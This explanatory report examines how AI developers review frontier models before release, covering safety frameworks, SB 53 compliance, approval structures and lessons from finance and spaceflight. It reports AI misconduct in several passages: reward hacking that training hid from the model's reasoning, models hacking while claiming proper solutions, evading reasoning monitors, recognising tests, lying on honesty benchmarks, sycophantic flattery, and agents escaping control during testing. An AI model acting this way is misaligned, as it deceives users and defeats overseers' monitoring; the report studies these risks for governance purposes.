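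Published cards can also change. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says that the company may update its cards from time to time, for example with new evaluations. The reviewer should therefore keep a dated copy of the version that the approver saw.

### Promises and practice

A reviewer can use the safety framework as a checklist and record each measure it requires, what triggers the measure, and the evidence that staff carried it out. The hardest disputes tend to be about triggers. If the company did not carry out a measure, the entry should explain either why nothing triggered it or who agreed to depart from the framework and why.

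GPT-5.3-Codex led to such a dispute within days of its release. In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, which took effect that January, by departing from its published framework. The group read the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, once a model was rated High for cybersecurity. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment.

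OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with the law. It argued that the framework requires these safeguards only when High cybersecurity ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, had found no such autonomy in the model. OpenAI had explained this reading in the system card at launch, but conceded there that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that the safeguards were needed regardless of autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

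The system card contains some evidence against OpenAI's position. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had to rely on substitutes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the model before launch, found that it was still making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of analysis. Government experts were working with the model, so this does not prove that it could have made the same progress alone. Even so, a reviewer would want OpenAI to explain the result before accepting that the trigger had not been met.

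OpenAI also applied a different burden of proof to each half of its rule. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but for autonomy it accepted a lack of evidence as enough reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would probably have had to apply them.

As a partial safeguard, OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, and it thought the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency towards misalignment. But the monitoring happened after use, so it could not stop harm as it occurred. OpenAI said that for this reason it would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which the company shows that its safeguards are sufficient. California's attorney general declined to say whether the state was investigating.

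A similar question arose in July 2026 about a more capable model that OpenAI was using internally. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model seemed to meet the framework's definition of Critical cybersecurity ability, which requires safeguards to be in place before development continues. OpenAI first publicly gave a model that rating in September, when it applied it to GPT-6 Astra. An internal model can trigger a requirement months before the company publishes a system card that outsiders can compare with the framework, so only a reviewer inside the company could have made this check in time.

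According to Gallagher, the framework that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published in August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, the honesty test that Meta also uses. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, clearly above the limit. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. If the framework had no exception for coding models, the release departed from it, and a reviewer should record the departure even if the reason was good.

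Anthropic has published a list of its own departures. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed on its policy page that it had fallen short of the letter of its policy in four ways during the first year:

- It finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
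- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to show that the model would stay below the threshold after a sixfold increase in scale, a margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk. The disclosure is a good example of recording small departures before anyone outside complains. The company responded to the late evaluations by extending the interval from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests are worse. That may well be right, but a company that relaxes a rule each time it breaks one will improve its compliance record without changing its behaviour, so reviewers should look at how the rules have changed as well as at the list of breaches.

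Under its current policy, Anthropic must either keep to the safeguards it describes in its Risk Reports or report noteworthy deviations. It shares the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, some of whom will have worked on those safeguards and can notice a mistake. About once a year, it also commissions an outside party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The review does not cover "substantive outcomes", so the outside party could confirm that the right people had approved a Risk Report without assessing whether the report was correct.

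### What happened in training

Some safety evidence depends on how the company trained the model. Developers often monitor a model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working on a problem, because plans to cheat may appear there. If training has penalised the model for writing down such plans, their absence is much weaker evidence of good behaviour. Many developers therefore try not to train on the content of the reasoning. To check whether a company has avoided this, a reviewer needs the training records, especially those showing what text the automated graders received and what they rewarded or penalised.

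Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon that shows what can happen when a company does train on the reasoning. To estimate the effect, Google analysed an existing small training run for signs of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task to score well without doing it properly. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks in which the model made no mention of what it was doing rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

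Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. If the number of hacks rose in line with the 26% increase in those features, there would have been 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible during training. In that run, the model kept mentioning its hacks at roughly the same rate, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the change in the first run. The figures show how much training on the reasoning can damage a safety signal, and that a company can detect the damage by measuring the model's actions separately from its reasoning. They do not show that Gemini 4 Argon learned to hide its hacking, because Google says the first run was not part of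 any production model.

A KL penalty, a common training setting that discourages a model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, can also make a model's reasoning misleading. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which openly available models trained with this penalty learned to hack while writing in their reasoning that they were solving the problem properly. A reviewer who asked only whether anyone had trained on the reasoning would have missed this.

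Few companies could answer every such question from their current records, since a large training run involves many people and thousands of small decisions. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI systems search them for problems, such as training processes or data that conflict with its published constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. This would give reviewers something to check the company's statements against, although they would also need to know how reliable those AI systems were.

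### When everything agrees and is still wrong

A model can be unsafe even if it and its documents pass all these checks. If a test is badly designed, the system card, the framework rating and the regulatory filing will still match, because they all repeat its result. They will also match if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

The tests and documents can also agree because nobody has yet measured a relevant property of the model. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control what it writes in its reasoning, which makes monitoring that reasoning less reliable. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the relevant benchmark did not exist. Google's model card could have described every test the company ran accurately and still omitted this. Reviewers should therefore repeat the comparison when new tests appear, for as long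 as a model remains in use.

Companies may also make their promises easier to keep. Critics could hold xAI to its framework because it set precise limits, but a vague framework is almost impossible to break. Gallagher thinks Anthropic wrote its legal framework to be easy to pass, and so expects that an auditor would find the company in compliance. Gallagher also reports the policy analyst Dean Ball's argument that SB 53 is arguably better for not prescribing the content of frameworks, since the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know which standards are best. If Ball is right, reviewers will for some time have to work with standards that companies write for themselves, so they should tell the approver how demanding each standard is, as well as whether the company met it.

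## What do legal and compliance reviewers have to clear?

At a release gate, legal reviewers work out which laws apply to a model and what the company may lawfully do and say. Compliance reviewers check that staff took the required steps and that the company can prove it. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, the legal question was whether OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards, and the compliance question was whether staff had put them in place.

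Both have work to do on each of the questions a company should settle before launch:

| Question | Legal reviewers decide | Compliance reviewers confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Which laws cover the model? | Where the model and the company fall within a law's definitions | The computing and revenue figures are right |
| Which company is the provider? | Which part of the corporate group owes each duty | That company has the staff and documents to carry it out |
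| Which filings are due before launch? | What each filing must contain | Each filing is complete and has an owner and a date |
| Are public safety claims accurate? | Whether a claim could mislead | A record supports each claim |
| What may the company redact? | Whether the law permits each redaction | The company has kept the full text and its reasons |
| Does anything else restrict release? | What export controls, privacy law, copyright and contracts allow | Staff have built the restrictions into the launch |

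### Which laws apply, and to whom

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a large group can't avoid these duties by putting its models in a small subsidiary. California also reconsiders the definitions every year, so whether a developer is covered may change.

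In the European Union, all providers of general-purpose models have transparency and copyright duties. The safety chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's page on the Code.

Legal reviewers also need to compare the company's own definitions with those in the law. SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people counts serious injuries as well as deaths, while OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers to "greater than 50 fatalities". An attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed none would exceed the law's threshold but not OpenAI's. OpenAI gives its figure only as an example of severe harm, so the framework may still cover such an attack, but the wording could lead a reviewer to exclude it by mistake.

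The responsible company can differ by market. OpenAI makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of OpenAI's most advanced models in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk, the EU's term for severe, large-scale risks from such models. The framework does not expressly give the Irish board power to stop a launch. The board's oversight will have little effect if the directors see the evidence only after executives in the United States have fixed the release date.

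Which company counts as the provider can also depend on the law. Anthropic reports that Anthropic Ireland, Limited provides Claude.ai in the EU for the purposes of the Digital Services Act, which regulates online services. A reviewer would still have to check which company provides the underlying model under the AI Act.

Plaintiffs don't have to follow a developer's internal division of duties when choosing whom to sue. In June 2026, Florida sued five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). California's lawsuit in November named the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, neither of which the framework makes responsible for compliance.

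### Filings, public claims and redactions

A system card can serve as the transparency report that SB 53 requires for each new or substantially modified frontier model, according to another law firm's guide, ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). OpenAI treats its European Model Report and its Californian transparency report as the same document. This avoids duplication, but reviewers have to check one text against two laws.

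Reviewers also have to check the release against the company's own promises. In September 2026, the Midas Project said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to for its Astra models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A compliance reviewer with a list of every promised document could have told the approver before launch whether anything was missing.

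SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. The explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes an exception for statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". To rely on it, a company needs a record of what it knew when it made the statement.

Reviewers should check claims about how a model is developed as well as claims about the finished product. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, and that it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, OpenAI responded that it has published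 technical reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

California brought that case under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, so checking a statement against SB 53 alone is not enough. The same month, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair-competition law in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins also points to AB 316, a California law that stops developers from defending a civil case by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

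The practical remedy is to attach evidence to each claim. If a draft announcement states that the company monitors "all" its agents, the evidence must cover experimental agents too. If the evidence covers only the agents that customers use, the announcement should limit its claim to those agents.

SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must justify the redactions. ZwillGen warns that excessive redaction could undermine the disclosure. Anthropic counts one of its Risk Reports as "significantly redacted" if someone who reads only the public version can't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. If such a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, an outside reviewer must examine a fuller version and comment publicly on whether the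 redactions were reasonable.

Other restrictions may be unrelated to AI safety law. Export controls can limit who may receive a model, and Anthropic's Fable 5 became subject to an export-control order. Contracts may give a partner access that the developer's safety policy would forbid. For this reason, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees its safety policy, checks that major contracts are consistent with that policy.

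Privacy law can affect the safety case. Monitoring conversations for signs of an attack may involve personal data, and if a country restricts that monitoring, the approver can't count on it there. Legal reviewers should therefore determine where the monitoring is allowed before the approver decides whether the residual risk is acceptable.

### Who controls the documents

At OpenAI, safety leaders, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and other executives can all propose changes to the legal framework. The legal function runs the process and decides which updates the framework needs. Material changes go to the Irish board and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board for oversight. OpenAI publishes these changes, with its reasons, within 30 days.

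This arrangement gives lawyers considerable influence over the promises that compliance staff later check. The European Code calls for signatories to define separate responsibilities for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Having both a general counsel and a chief compliance officer helps keep these roles separate, provided the compliance officer can report a breach to the board without the general counsel's agreement.

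Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that this made Anthropic the first major AI company to explain in detail how it would comply with SB 53. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage and loss of control, along with security for model weights and incident response. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the company's separate Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and describes what Anthropic considers best practice, even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it.

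This split lets safety staff set ambitious goals without turning each one into a legal duty. It also means Anthropic can drop a voluntary promise, as it did in February 2026 with its commitment to pause, without necessarily changing what the law requires of it.

OpenAI also has two documents, but they are harder to separate. Its legal framework refers to an appendix of its Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety policy, for details of how it governs deployment. Legal reviewers have to decide whether that reference makes the appendix binding under SB 53. A company that keeps its documents fully separate avoids this problem, but its most demanding promises may have no legal force.

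### When lawyers hold the safety findings

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice. Executives need this protection so they can ask whether a launch would break the law without giving a future opponent in court a record of the conversation. Privilege becomes a problem when safety findings reach the company through its lawyers.

If agents escape from a test environment and the general counsel commissions an investigation, the resulting report may be the best account of what went wrong. But the lawyers may restrict it because sharing it could waive legal privilege. The engineers who design the next model's safeguards might then see only a summary, and the person approving that model's release might not learn that the same weakness remains.

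Under Anthropic's rules, outside reviewers receive the company's Risk Report without redactions, except those it needs to obey the law or preserve its legal rights. For example, it may withhold information if sharing it would endanger the right to treat it as confidential. Anthropic expects such redactions to be uncommon and says it would not redact information merely because it is sensitive.

Regulators can also struggle to obtain findings. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. In September, Knowles (*Katherine Robertson*, 2026) reported that Alabama had a similar complaint about its own subpoena. Privilege may not have been the reason in either state, but both disputes suggest that officials can't rely on getting a full account after something goes wrong.

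Privilege generally protects legal advice rather than the underlying facts, so a company can keep the two in separate documents. Engineers can record what the model did and which safeguards failed, and lawyers can assess the company's liability in a memo. If the memo contains a safety finding that is missing from the engineers' record, someone should add it to the record before the approver decides. The drawback is that a court may later order the company to hand over the engineers' record.

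SB 53 also protects staff who assess or manage critical safety incidents when they report serious dangers or violations to the authorities. The text of the law, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, requires large developers to give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Institute for Law & AI welcomes the wider range of problems that employees can now report, including false statements about a company's framework, but considers the protections only a partial success.

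### Precise promises and legal risk

SB 53 made safety frameworks enforceable, which also gave lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its voluntary three-month deadline. If the same deadline were in its SB 53 framework today, a similar disclosure could amount to admitting a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. A cautious lawyer might suggest promising to test "regularly" rather than by a set deadline.

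OpenAI's framework is much more precise about procedure than about risk, so a compliance reviewer can check whether a deadline was met far more easily than whether a safety margin was appropriate. The framework requires OpenAI to publish material changes within 30 days and to review the framework at least every 12 months. But it doesn't define the safety margins, and OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts but doesn't have to. This vagueness isn't necessarily the lawyers' doing, since many of these risks are hard to quantify.

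Liability for misleading statements might also make companies say less. A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* argued that this liability gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all. tlevin replied that a penalty for false statements made in bad faith does more good than harm if the law also forces companies to disclose enough detail. The commenter answered that this doesn't help with podcasts and blog posts, where companies can stay silent. For a release gate, tlevin's argument is stronger because the required reports matter more than interviews, although the public may lose some candid discussion.

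The penalties are modest. Before passing SB 53, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation and added the good-faith exception, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Even for a company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Repeated violations would cost more, and the damage to a company's reputation could be worse than the fine.

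The case for enforceable wording is that it makes a promise more credible. When Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus in 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. Anthropic's version history page did not explicitly highlight the change, though it linked to a marked-up document that discussed it. Anthropic has since argued that SB 53 ensures companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly".

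Binding rules can also reassure a developer that its rivals face the same constraints. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but called for a stronger version in August 2026. An expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI could be seeking both the reassurance and the advantage.

A company can avoid arguments about what "regularly" means by committing to a precise testing deadline, and still allow for delays. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that under SB 53 a company basically has to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed". If a deadline proves unrealistic, the company can change it openly before the release. It can also write an exception for late testing into the rule, under which the model stays unreleased until a named executive has reviewed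 the delay and published the reasons.

### Veto or advice

OpenAI's framework provides for continuing legal and compliance reviews but doesn't say that the reviewers can veto a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and the officer also decides how to interpret the safety policy.

The argument for giving lawyers a veto is that executives have no right to neglect a legal duty so they can launch earlier, and they can easily ignore advice when a competitor has just released a new model. But a lawyer's job is to protect the company, whose legal interests can differ from the public's interest in safety. A lawyer might want to withhold an embarrassing test result that would help customers protect themselves. Many legal questions also have no certain answer, and a lawyer who would be blamed for a bad launch but get little credit for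 a good one has a reason to say no too often.

Giving legal and compliance reviewers a limited power to hold a release seems better than giving them a general veto or a purely advisory role. Compliance reviewers should be able to stop a launch when a required filing is missing or a required test is unfinished, and lift the hold once staff have done the work. Legal reviewers should be able to stop a launch that a law or government order clearly prohibits. On uncertain questions, such as whether a court would find a safety claim misleading, they should advise, and an approver who rejects the advice should record why. Neither group should be able to remove a safety finding from the approver's papers or treat legal clearance as evidence that the model is safe.

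## Who should approve a release, and what makes approval more than a formality?

After reviewers have tested a model, compared the documents and settled the legal questions, someone still has to decide whether to accept the residual risk. Approval is a formality if it would be given whatever the evidence showed. For it to be more than that, the approver must understand the evidence and be able to refuse without wrecking their career, and colleagues must be willing to tell them what is wrong.

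### Who decides at the main developers

| Company | Who prepares the case | Who decides | Who stands above them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts, with comments from other staff | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must sometimes approve too |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | The board and its Safety and Security Committee |
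| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | A corporate council | Google's wider management |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | The board, which oversees compliance |

Anthropic's policy requires both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy as a result. The policy doesn't explain what happens if they disagree. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with the power to elect directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the case for going ahead.

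The board and the trust approve Anthropic's Risk Reports, which do not accompany each release. If they approve a report in January and Anthropic releases a new model in March, the policy does not require them to vote on the March release. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployments, and Anthropic may have to publish a separate analysis of the model. When Anthropic starts using a model internally between reports, the next report must explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. The company can learn from a bad decision this way, but the review happens too late to prevent it.

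At OpenAI, the people who know the evidence best advise on a release, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Under Appendix B of the company's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints, can recommend a release, ask for more testing or propose stricter conditions. The chief executive or delegate then makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI was already describing the group's role this way in May 2024, when it said the group made recommendations "ahead of deployment". Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, quoted that statement in a letter to Sam Altman.

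OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can request information and review executives' actions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on the committee when OpenAI created it in May 2024, so he helped oversee his own decisions. He left that September, and OpenAI said the committee would have the authority to delay a launch until safety concerns were resolved. Appendix B lets the committee see the process but doesn't require it to vote on each release, so it can step in only if it learns of a problem early enough.

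Google DeepMind relies on councils. Under the February 2025 version of its safety framework, a model that had reached one of the serious capability levels could become generally available only after a corporate governance body found the safety case adequate. Such bodies included an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council. A council can bring more expertise to a decision than one executive can, but outsiders can't tell which members would be held responsible for a mistake.

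Meta names the executives who approve releases but is unclear about whether one approval is enough. One passage of its framework allows either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk to approve a model, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Under the first passage, the Director, who also carries out the risk assessment, could approve a release alone on the basis of that assessment.

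The AI Office's Code of Practice tries to prevent this kind of overlap. It presumes that a signatory has allocated responsibility properly if executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks they create, while another executive who runs neither, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how they manage those risks. A board committee oversees the process, and someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the process is working. Smaller companies can use a simpler structure. The Code calls for the people in these roles to have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

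Companies can depart from this pattern if they show that another arrangement works. In October 2024, Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Someone who holds both jobs understands the models unusually well but might not count as an independent monitor under the Code, so their company may need to give the monitoring role to someone else. The Code does not specify which executive should have the final say on a release.

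### What a signature can mean

A signature on a release form can mean "I was told", "I reviewed", "I certify" or "I am liable". Anthropic's directors have usually been told about the release. A member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has reviewed the evidence and had a chance to question it. Someone who certifies vouches for a specific statement that could later prove false, such as that the tested and released models have the same weights. Liability adds a personal penalty, which can fall on someone who never read the evidence if reading it was part of their job.

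The published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta identify the approvers but set no personal penalty for approving a release carelessly. They also don't specify how much an approver must read, so a chief executive who approves a model after a ten-minute briefing may comply as fully as one who first spends two days questioning the testers.

A company can help make approval more than a formality by writing out what each person vouches for. The head of testing can certify the results, and an engineer can certify the version. The approver can certify that they have read the full summary, heard any objections from the people who made them, and accepted the remaining risk. Requiring the approver to certify that they personally checked hundreds of jailbreak attempts, which they can't do, teaches people to sign without reading.

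Adding more signatures does not necessarily make a decision safer. If three approvers each have a 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw and examine the evidence independently, all three will miss it 12.5% of the time. If they all rely on the same summary that omits the flaw, they will miss it every time. Each may also sign more readily because two others are supposed to be checking.

### Signatures in finance and spaceflight

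The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify that they have reviewed each periodic financial report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially false statement. They must also take responsibility for the internal controls that produce the figures and tell the auditors about any significant weaknesses. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if they did so wilfully.

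The duty to maintain controls is the more useful part for AI companies, because executives who only had to report what they knew would have a reason to know as little as possible. Many executives ask the managers below them to certify their own parts of the accounts, which creates a chain of people who can each explain a number.

Criminal liability has proved harder to impose than the law suggests. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face charges under the act. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty over the fraud, and several testified against him, but a jury acquitted him of every charge in 2005. Proving what an executive knew about an uncertain risk from an AI model would probably be at least as hard as proving what an executive knew about fraudulent accounts.

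Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, avoids some of this difficulty. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can act against the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach, without having to prove that the manager knew about it.

One case under the regime closely resembles a release decision. In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, which then failed for many of the bank's 5.2 million customers. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after finding that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB's main supplier was ready. In some of its assurances, the supplier had said only that it expected its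 own subcontractors to be ready in time. An AI executive who accepts a statement that a monitoring system "will be in place by launch" is relying on the same kind of assurance.

NASA's space shuttle programme shows how a careful approval procedure can lose the most important evidence. Before each flight, contractors and managers certified that their parts of the shuttle were ready, and the certifications went up through several levels to a flight readiness review. Challenger passed its review in January 1986. The evening before launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that the rockets' rubber seals might fail in the cold. The company recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C).

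NASA managers challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's executives then talked among themselves, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign an approval, so a vice-president at headquarters signed it instead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven people on board died.

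The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger disaster, found that the officials who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol, the contractor, had originally recommended not launching. Their paperwork showed that Thiokol supported the launch. The Commission also found that Thiokol's management had changed its position, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan added that managers had broken few rules. Over several years they had seen damage to the seals on flights that landed safely, and had come to treat it as normal.

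AI developers could repeat either mistake. An engineer's warning in a meeting may become "some concerns, now resolved" in the summary that reaches the chief executive. A company that has released several models with an imperfect safeguard, without a disaster, may come to accept the flaw even though each new model can do more harm.

### Did personal certification change behaviour?

The best evidence comes from accounting and is mixed. Lobo and Zhou, in *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (2006), found that companies reported more cautiously after the act, using less discretion to raise reported profits and recognising losses more quickly than gains.

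Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found a similar decline in the use of accounting estimates to improve results. They also found that companies had begun to manipulate their results more through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward, and concluded that companies had switched from one method to the other. Auditors find these business decisions harder to challenge.

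Neither result isolates the effect of a signature. The act also changed auditing, penalties and the duties of boards, and the scandals had made everyone more careful. Other studies measured how investors reacted to a narrower event, a 2002 order that made the heads of several hundred large companies swear to their accounts. Hirtle (2006) found that the shares of 42 bank holding companies rose when their executives certified. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) studied a broader group of companies and found no meaningful effect. Investors' reactions are also only indirect evidence about what executives did.

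Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority reported in 2020 that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the Senior Managers Regime had improved individual behaviour. The firms were answering their own supervisor, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

Psychologists have had even less success finding an effect from small changes to how people sign. A well-known 2012 paper claimed that people were more honest if they signed a form before filling it in. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (2020), by Kristal and colleagues, including the original authors, failed to reproduce the effect. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021 because of fabricated data. The experiments tested where on a form people sign, so they do not show that signatures are useless.

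On this evidence, adding a signature line to an unchanged process would probably achieve little at an AI company. Certification seems more likely to help when it forces executives to build the controls they need to sign with confidence. The accounting studies also suggest that if executives must certify a model's results on one set of tests, staff may improve those results without reducing the underlying risk.

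### When the launch date is already fixed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and explained what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests, and a small group of ordinary users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They had only their impressions to go on, because none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up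 and thumbs-down ratings, since people tend to reward agreement. Users in the trial may therefore have liked the update partly because it was sycophantic.

OpenAI said it would start explicitly approving a model's behaviour for each launch, and would treat problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned to let volunteers test models earlier, add sycophancy to its launch tests and announce smaller updates more openly. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, over deception and failure to follow instructions, fits this policy. But OpenAI appears to have had test results as well, so it is harder to know whether a worried tester's impression alone would now stop a launch.

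Commercial pressure can also affect a decision before the approver sees any results. According to a letter from twenty House Democrats, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep the launches on schedule, an account the Democrats took from *The New York Times*. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from the group's leader, Greg Casar, in August.

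On the day of the Democrats' letter, OpenAI said that when engineers replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. Engineers who build a monitor after an incident know what to look for, so the replay probably overstates how well the monitors would have worked at the time. Still, the result suggests that the two employees were worried about the right thing.

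A company can reduce the pressure by announcing a launch date only after the model has passed the gate, or by leaving enough time in the schedule for a failed test and a second attempt. It can also avoid paying bonuses for on-time launches to the approver or the staff who assess risk. The AI Office's Code treats suitable incentives and independence for risk staff as signs of a healthy risk culture. The chief executive will still have an interest in beating a competitor, which is a good reason to require a second approver who does not share it as strongly.

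### Outside reviewers

Outside reviewers have less to lose by disagreeing, provided that the developer doesn't control their income. Anthropic's unusually detailed rules exclude reviewing organisations that have a financial interest in the company. The individual reviewers and their managers can't have such an interest either, or a close personal relationship with anyone at Anthropic. The company also wants to avoid reviewers whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work for AI developers. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewers and has been able to request a review itself.

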